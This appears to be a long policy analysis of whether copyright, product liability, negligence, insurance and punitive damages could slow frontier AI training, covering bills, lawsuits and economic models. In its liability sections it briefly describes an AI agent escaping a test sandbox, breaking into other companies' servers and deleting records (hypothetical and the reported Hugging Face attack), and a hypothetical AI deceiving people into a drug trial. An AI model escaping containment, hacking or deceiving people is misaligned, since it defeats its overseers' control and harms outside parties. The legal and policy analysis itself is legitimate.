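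Copyright would slow AI training only if owners refused to license their works, or at least bargained slowly. The settlement with Anthropic suggests that mass refusal is unlikely. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the listed works and opted out for only 1,802, or 0.4%. This is weak evidence, because the settlement concerned past copying and rejecting it would not have kept the books out of Claude. But owners who accept $3,000 for a book that a company has already pirated may well accept a reasonable fee for its use in training the next model.

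Creators who want income and people who want to slow AI training could work together on disclosure of training data, which helps authors claim payment and helps regulators see what goes into a model. They would disagree about collective licensing, because creators should welcome the income, while people who want to slow training should prefer the delays of individual consent.

Butterick worries about both copyright and AI catastrophe but does not think one law would address both. He has long expected a catastrophe from AI that fails to do what people intended, yet he dismisses a global ban as unrealistic because no country would make itself poorer by accepting one. He also doubts that new federal laws would help while prosecutors decline to use existing ones, though private copyright lawsuits do not depend on prosecutors.

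### Rules that miss the danger

Copyright restricts a model according to who owns its training data, which is almost unrelated to what the model can do. A harmless model that writes love poems may infringe thousands of copyrights, while a dangerous one trained on openly licensed code and then rewarded for breaking into computers may infringe none. A compute threshold is also an imperfect proxy for danger, but larger training runs do tend to produce more capable models.

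A judge applying the four fair use factors can't consider whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon. This mismatch is unsurprising given the law's age. *Zombie Copyright* (Lessig 2026) describes how Congress rewrote American copyright law in 1976 with commercial publishers in mind, and how the same words later came to cover ordinary people sharing photographs online, which nobody in Congress had considered. Lessig doubts that old statutes strike a sensible balance when courts extend them to new technologies.

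People who want to slow all frontier models could accept copyright limits even though they are indiscriminate. Limits on training with scientific publishers' text might even keep some dangerous biological knowledge out of models, but they would also hold back medical research. Developers could still license the journals, so the limits would mainly restrict those that could not afford to.

### Rich firms and foreign data centres

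The government argues in its brief that only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay licence fees, and that licensing would give them an oligopoly. Mullin expects California's disclosure bill to have the same effect, because independent programmers and non-profits can't hire compliance staff the way large companies can. Recent amendments exempt universities and public bodies, which addresses only part of his objection.

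Legislators could tie fees to revenue, or apply the duties only to developers above a compute threshold. Either change would protect small developers, but neither would make the rule more effective at slowing frontier training, because the few companies that train frontier models are also the ones best able to pay.

The last objection is that training would move abroad. According to Malay Mail's *OpenAI, Google push US to allow AI training on copyrighted content* (2025), the two companies told the White House in March 2025 that American companies needed broad freedom to train on copyrighted works, and OpenAI warned that China could otherwise gain an advantage. The U.S. government repeated the argument about foreign competitors in 2026, according to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026). Companies could also move training to Japan or Singapore, which both have broad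 copyright exceptions for data analysis. Training abroad can protect a company from copyright claims at home. In its case against Stability, Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

A country can regulate the models that companies sell there, wherever they trained them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, for example, says that its copyright duties apply regardless of where training takes place. A country's courts can also hear claims against foreign developers. On 13 November 2026, Ontario's Court of Appeal let Canadian news publishers continue their lawsuit against OpenAI, which had wanted an American court to hear it, according to HeadTopics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*.

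Rules that require models sold in America or Europe to be trained on licensed text could probably secure payment for authors, because few frontier developers would give up either market to avoid paying for books. The rules would do less to slow research, because a company could train a model on unlicensed text in Japan, use it only inside its own laboratory to design a successor, then train the successor on licensed text and sell it.

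## Liability rules for developers: laws, bills and lawsuits

Copyright owners sue developers over the material used to train models, and other people sue over what the models later did, such as families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide. In November 2026 four non-profits asked a court to stop five companies from developing more capable models. Most liability rules protect people who use a finished product, so they are poorly suited to accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hadn't bought anything from the developer.

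### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant who alleges negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. A claimant who alleges product liability must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but usually does not have to show that the developer was careless. Many US states narrow this difference by requiring proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, which a careful developer would presumably have used.

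Product liability is often strict, so even a careful developer can be liable, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective. American courts drop that requirement for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and make whoever causes the damage pay for it.

Until recently, judges tended to treat software as a service, which made product liability claims nearly impossible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the chatbot platform Character.AI was a product, in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The judge also rejected the company's defence that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words (Dinçer, 2025, *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

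Batt and Dinçer (2025) report in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that seven more product liability suits followed that month, this time against OpenAI. An order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding. These cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product in California, but they all concern chatbot users.

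### One escaped agent under three standards

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent in a sandbox. The agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about, reaches the internet, enters a freight company's servers and deletes its booking records. The company spends $2 million restoring them and loses $10 million in business. It has no contract with the developer.

The freight company's most natural claim is negligence. Since July 2026 a developer can hardly deny that such an escape is foreseeable, so the dispute would be about whether it took reasonable care. The freight company has a good case if a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff let the test continue, but it may lose if the developer followed the industry's best practice and the flaw was unknown. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

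California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that this does not create strict liability, because the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

Even a careless developer might not have to pay the full $12 million, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. The freight company would have to persuade a judge that deleting its records counts as property damage.

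A product liability claim would probably fail sooner, because the developer had not supplied the agent to anyone. The company bringing the claim could reply that the agent ran on a model already on sale, but the fault might be in the sandbox, which the developer does not sell.

Under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, the company would only need to show that the agent caused its loss, though it might still have trouble recovering the lost business. But it would first have to convince a judge that testing frontier agents is abnormally dangerous, as blasting is. Judges consider, among other things, whether reasonable care can remove the risk and how common the activity is. Executives' admissions that they cannot reliably control their models would help the company on the first point. The second would be harder because AI agents are now in ordinary commercial use.

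| Basis of the claim | What the freight company must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of care, causation and a loss that courts compensate | Evidence of carelessness, and the rule on financial losses |
| American product liability | A defect in a product the developer supplied | The agent was never on sale |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage and the link between them | Companies cannot claim |
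| Strict liability for dangerous activities | That the agent caused the loss | A judge must first extend the rule to AI testing |

### The European directive and the one the Commission withdrew

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added the 9th by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

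A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, and that the Directive removes all caps on what a manufacturer might owe. People can also claim for lost data that they did not use exclusively for work.

Most people could not prove a defect in a model with a trillion parameters, so the Directive's rules on evidence may matter more than its list of the damage it covers. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

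The developer also remains responsible after release. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, the old rules still cover a model released before 9 December, but a substantial update can bring it under the new ones. Frontier developers update their models so often that most models will probably come under the new rules quickly.

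One important defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove it under tight conditions. The defence might protect a developer whose model behaves in a way that no existing test could have revealed, but it would be much less convincing if the developer's own researchers had already published a warning about that behaviour.

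Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so it would not help the freight company. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped, because it covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during what *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) calls a "soul-searching exercise" about over-regulation. A European freight company therefore has to rely on its country's ordinary negligence law.

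Member states had until 9 December to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. By June only Hungary had adopted its legislation, while ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government expected to meet the deadline. The delay matters because a claimant generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until it has been written into national law.

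Britain may also bring software and AI under its strict product liability rules. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this on 8 October and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

### American bills to widen or narrow liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, so developers could no longer argue that they only provide a service. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. For defective design, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

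The bill would also bar the developer from using its terms of service to make customers waive their rights. A business that merely uses the developer's model could usually leave a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach, which would shift the claim towards the developer. Claimants would have four years to sue. They could also sue over harm that occurred before the Act, though applying it retroactively may be unconstitutional in some cases. But only individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under the bill, so the freight company would probably need one of those officials to take up its case.

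| Bill | Standard | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defect, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability | Injury, property damage, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Introduced September 2025; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Strict liability | Injury to a chatbot's users | In an Assembly committee, November 2026 |
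| RISE Act | Shield, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Errors when professionals use AI for clients | Introduced June 2025; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Shield, except for intentional or reckless harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Before the state Senate in April 2026 |

Marsha Blackburn's draft is part of the same proposal as her testing programme. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), claimants would not have to prove that a better design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".

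New Jersey's bill is stricter. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, it would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury to a user from the chatbot's use, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The bill would also impose privacy and operating rules, with a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation. Its strict liability covers only injuries to users, so a developer would have to pay a user injured by its chatbot's misleading medical advice but not a hospital that its escaped agent shut down.

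Other proposals would shield developers from liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote the RISE Act for cases in which a doctor or lawyer relies on an AI tool and the tool's mistake harms a patient or client. The developer would be immune if it had published documents describing the model and how it is supposed to behave. The bill would not affect the freight company, since no professional was using the agent on anyone's behalf.

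The Illinois bill would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so the bill would also protect a developer that was merely careless. Strangely, the developer could still owe the freight company $12 million, because that loss is far below the bill's threshold, but might owe nothing if the same carelessness had let the agent do $2 billion of damage.

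After the Hugging Face attack, some members of Congress became more interested in liability for hacking by AI agents. On 30 September, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for those who make and use advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Neither effort had produced a law by the November elections.

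### SB 1047 and what the companies have asked for

The fullest debate about developer liability took place in California in 2024. That February, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, before using or releasing it, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Early versions would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for breaking these rules even if no one had been hurt.

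Anthropic objected to this power. In a letter to Wiener in July 2024, it offered to support the bill if he greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurred and instead held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. A court would then consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that safety practices were still too new for officials to prescribe, and that liability would give companies a reason to develop good ones themselves. It also wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency to oversee frontier models.

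Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency from the bill, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, and limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or $43 million for the example run. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

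Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the transparency law SB 53, which does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

Anthropic has since supported both liability and stronger controls before harm occurs. In April 2026 it opposed the Illinois shield. Amodei's November essay combines liability with a power to block training, a form of the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to limit in 2024. His position on liability has been fairly steady, since both the letter and the essay rely on negligence and neither proposes strict liability.

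OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026, arguing for consistent rules across the country. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to Florida's lawsuit in September by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to a lawsuit against one developer, but it leaves open whether a common rule should hold developers liable or protect them from liability.

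### State lawsuits that would restrict training

Several plaintiffs now want injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, against AI development itself. Unlike damages, an injunction can come before an injury. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes an earlier class action, from June 2023 and mainly about privacy, that asked a federal court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and their further development until the company met certain conditions. No court ordered the freeze.

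Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists the suit's claims as deceptive trade practices, negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (interference with the health or comfort of the community).

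On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. In his motion, he uses the company's own warnings as evidence and argues that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

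If the judge agreed, OpenAI would need something like a training licence, but without an agency to issue it or published standards to meet. The order would cover small models as well as frontier ones. It might not stop OpenAI from training outside Florida, because the state law that Uthmeier cites allows injunctions "throughout the state". OpenAI had paused training its most capable models three days before the motion. The company can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, while Florida can reply that OpenAI could end it at any time. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

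Eight more states, including Iowa, Kansas and Arizona, sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and they want penalties and damages. They also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). There is no accepted test for that, so such an order could amount to a ban. OpenAI says it has added protections for young users and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

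### The November suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development* reports that the freeze would last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control.

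The plaintiffs do not have to prove negligence or a defect, because they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. It forbids unlawful or unfair business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that could cause catastrophe, and that this violates the state's policies on AI safety and on unauthorised access to computers. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the complaint, says it is "patently illegal" for a company to release products it knows are unsafe (Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

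A private plaintiff can use this law only if it has lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms of advancing AI. That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering one of Aetna's policies. The non-profits will still have to show that they responded to a real threat to their work and did not divert resources just to be able to sue.

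The plaintiffs' evidence of danger comes largely from the defendants. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI development turns out disastrously, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The plaintiffs also point to past incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents are stronger legal evidence than the forecasts because the harm has already happened, but they support an order to secure test environments better than they support a freeze on all more capable models.

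The companies are likely to reply that legislators should make such a decision. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and they cannot use it to forbid something that another law clearly permits. SB 53 supports the first argument because the legislature considered frontier models and chose to require disclosure. It supports the second less, because requiring a company to publish its safety framework is not the same as permitting it to train any model it wants.

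A judge who granted the freeze would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at programming and worse at chemistry, and the companies could disagree with the plaintiffs about every release. But the court could compare each new model with an existing one, and it would not have to define superintelligence. A California court could also enforce the order more easily than a Florida court could, because four of the five companies have their headquarters in California.

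An early injunction could be expensive for the plaintiffs. California law generally requires a private plaintiff who wins one before trial to post security, which would compensate the defendants if the court later decided the order was wrong. If the cluster in the example run stood idle, its developer would lose $4.8 million a day in chip rental, and there are five defendants. They could reduce the loss by using the chips for inference, and the judge would decide how much security to require, but even a small fraction of the loss could be more than the four non-profits can afford.

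The case is at an early stage. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies' first formal answers were not due before mid-December. Outside court, the Irreplaceable Education Fund has called on the new Congress to begin with a freeze, and the plaintiffs want federal safety standards, independent oversight and strict liability for AI companies.

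## Whether liability would change the decision to train

Unless a court orders a developer to stop, liability slows training only to the extent that the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes, and no company can pay more than it owns. This limit hardly matters for harms a developer could pay for, such as the hacking of a freight company, but it removes most of the incentive to slow down when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

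### The limit set by a company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, a company that cares only about money will go ahead with a risky project if:

gain > cost of precautions + probability of accident × (assets or harm, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can pay at most that much in damages, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. If the run would earn it $5 billion, it would still train, even though the expected harm is twice the gain. Shavell illustrated the same problem with an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

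A real developer's limit is of the same order of magnitude. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that value, its owners would expect to lose $2 billion from the training run in the example, which is still less than the gain. Victims would probably recover much less than the owners lost, because most of the company's value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would wipe out.

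Companies can also lower the limit themselves. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) model a business that borrows against its assets so that lenders are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. They find that it borrows more this way than is good for society. If the $1 trillion developer owed secured lenders $400 billion, its victims could collect at most $600 billion. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point, though companies usually borrow for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

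Long-term computing contracts also make training more attractive. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, writing in Common Dreams in October, cited reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A developer that must pay for computing whether or not it uses it saves little by postponing a training run.

The calculation also uses the developer's own estimate of the risk. If its managers believe the chance of disaster is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, they expect to pay $100 million.

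### Negligence, insurance and bonds

Suppose the $1 trillion developer could spend $900 million on safeguards that cut the chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.02%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, so the safeguards are well worth buying. The run's expected cost to society, including the safeguards, would then be $2.9 billion, and a gain of $5 billion would justify it.

Under strict liability, the developer doesn't buy the safeguards, because they cost $900 million and reduce its expected payments by only $800 million. Under negligence, it buys them if courts accept them as reasonable care, because doing so saves it the whole $1 billion. Shavell found that, for this reason, limited assets weaken precautions less under negligence than under strict liability.

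But a careful developer then pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it trains whenever the gain exceeds $900 million. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* describes the same flaw in manufacturing, where a company that meets the standard of care has no reason to consider injuries when it decides how much to produce. Amodei's proposal, which relies on negligence, would therefore do more to make training runs safer than to reduce their number.

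Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for harm beyond its assets, because the insurer charges for the full expected loss in advance. If the insurer can check the safeguards, full cover costs $2 billion with them and $10 billion without, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If it can't check them, it has to charge everyone $10 billion, and the developer has no reason to buy safeguards because they don't reduce its premium.

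A bond is money that the developer deposits before training and loses if the accident happens. It can't raise the penalty above the developer's assets, but it keeps the money away from other creditors. It also costs the developer money even if there is no accident. If the developer could earn three percentage points more on the money elsewhere, a $100 billion bond held for a year costs it $3 billion.

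| Rule | Does the developer buy the safeguards? | It trains if its gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for society | Yes | $2.9 billion |
| No liability | No | $0 |
| Negligence | Yes | $0.9 billion |
| Strict liability | No | $1 billion |
| Strict liability with a $100 billion bond | No | $4 billion |
| Full insurance, insurer can check safeguards | Yes | $2.9 billion |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check them | No | $10 billion |

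The bond discourages safe and dangerous runs almost equally, since most of its cost comes from tying up money. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell found that a related rule, which lets only companies with enough assets take part in an activity, keeps out some companies whose activity would do more good than harm. In AI, such a rule would keep out start-ups and leave only the developers that train the largest models.

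### Insurance that nobody sells

Insurance with inspection gives the best result in the table, but no insurer offers anything close to $10 trillion in cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, reports that Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

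National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's insurance did not even fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

A law that required full cover would therefore amount to a training ban until insurers could provide it. Requiring only $50 million of cover would have almost no effect, because at a 0.1% risk the fair premium is $50,000. Legislators could choose an amount in between, perhaps with developers pooling their money, but developers would still not pay for harm above that amount.

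Many insurers are reducing their exposure to AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't mean every policy contains one. The broker Marsh called excluding AI a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

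These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses its insurance cover might buy fewer AI tools, which would reduce what a developer can earn from its next model, but this would discourage training only weakly and indirectly. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that policy should make insurance speed up the use of AI. Insurance could still make developers more careful, since insurers often test a model before they cover it.

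### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil wants courts to award them when an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster too large to insure. The developer would then owe the damages after the modest injury, when it could still afford to pay them.

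*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, in which a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected uninsurable harm would be $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

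Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share.

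EP measures how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the injuries, so victims whose injuries are more closely connected to the catastrophic risk receive more.

To apply this to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, suppose OpenAI's agents did $5 million in damage, $4 million of it to Hugging Face. Suppose also that all the injuries were equally connected to the catastrophic risk, and that the catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion. These figures are invented, and the award depends on what chance of catastrophe the jury accepts.

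| Chance of catastrophe | Expected uninsurable harm (N) | Punitive award to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $800 million |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about this chance, and the award would change by the same factor. Weil suggests testing whether a model can cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. He also points out that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict their rules should be. But a regulator can set one rule for the industry, while different juries might reach very different figures for similar accidents.

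American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Hugging Face might try to show by pointing to the staff's decision to continue the evaluation after an alarm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Nine times the $4 million in compensation is $36 million, far below the highest award in the table. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could adopt his reform, but they can't override the constitutional limit.

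Even an award of the full expected harm might not change the decision to train, because a near miss may never happen. In the original example without safeguards, N is $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the developer expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and another $1 billion for the catastrophe. It still trains, because it expects to gain $5 billion before those payments. Liability would stop it only if the chance of a near miss exceeded 40%. A court could raise the award to allow for near misses that never happen, but the jury would then have to estimate another uncertain number.

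Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making catastrophe much less likely. He relies on the EP term to discourage this. The term would reduce the award when an injury is weak evidence about the larger danger, but it can't produce an award when no injury occurs.

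### What liability did in other industries

The Texas oil industry provides some of the best evidence that companies change their behaviour when the law ensures they can pay for the damage they cause. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare small companies, which could previously escape large bills through bankruptcy, with large ones, which mostly could not.

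*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably in the two years after the change, while large drillers' violations stayed about the same. Many small companies also cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Insurance therefore changed both how carefully companies drilled and how much. But insurers could base premiums on each driller's safety record, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

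Companies can also transfer their liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies often sell low-revenue oil and gas wells to companies with less revenue, and that the wells are then less likely to be sealed. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI developer might similarly train a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company liable too.

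In medicine, liability seems to have affected the amount of care more than its safety. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for negligent treatment but family members treated there could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who feared lawsuits apparently ordered extra care that did little good. A developer might likewise respond to liability with more paperwork and tests that would look good in court.

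Liability can sharply reduce an activity. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine helped drive most American manufacturers out of that market, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund to keep the rest from leaving. The vaccine did far more good than harm, which suggests that slowing AI through the courts could also deter training that would be worth doing.

The evidence from oil spills and nuclear power is harder to interpret. Congress raised tanker owners' liability in 1990 but also required double hulls, and either change could have reduced spills. BP had enough assets to pay more than $60 billion after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but the prospect of paying that much had not prevented the accident.

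American nuclear operators have had limited liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also requires them to buy insurance. Regulators also set detailed safety rules, so the industry's good safety record doesn't show how the cap affected the care operators took. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

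### Objections from Sachs and replies from Weil

Liability gives a developer no extra reason to avoid an accident that kills everyone. The owners would lose their company and their lives whether or not the law made them pay, and no court would be left to hear a claim. Liability can affect such a risk only if it applies to smaller accidents that happen first, as in Weil's scheme.

Sachs starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. He calls it a privilege the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm companies do to others. That assumption fails in a catastrophe because nobody can pay for the damage afterwards. In Common Dreams, he concludes that only rules set in advance can work, including licences, independent testing and a legal power to stop training.

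His argument is strong for an irreversible catastrophe, but weaker for an accident that costs a few billion dollars, which a large developer could pay for. He also wants developers to carry insurance and pay into compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. Executives who override safety findings would be personally liable, and neither the company nor its insurers would be allowed to cover what they owed. Shavell noted in 1986 that the threat of prison can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by damages.

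Proving causation is another difficulty. In Weil's own example, Meta releases a model for anyone to download. Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and a carelessly tested OpenAI model hurts someone. Meta's release helped cause the injury, but no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible. Liability therefore misses much of the harm that developers do by speeding up the race.

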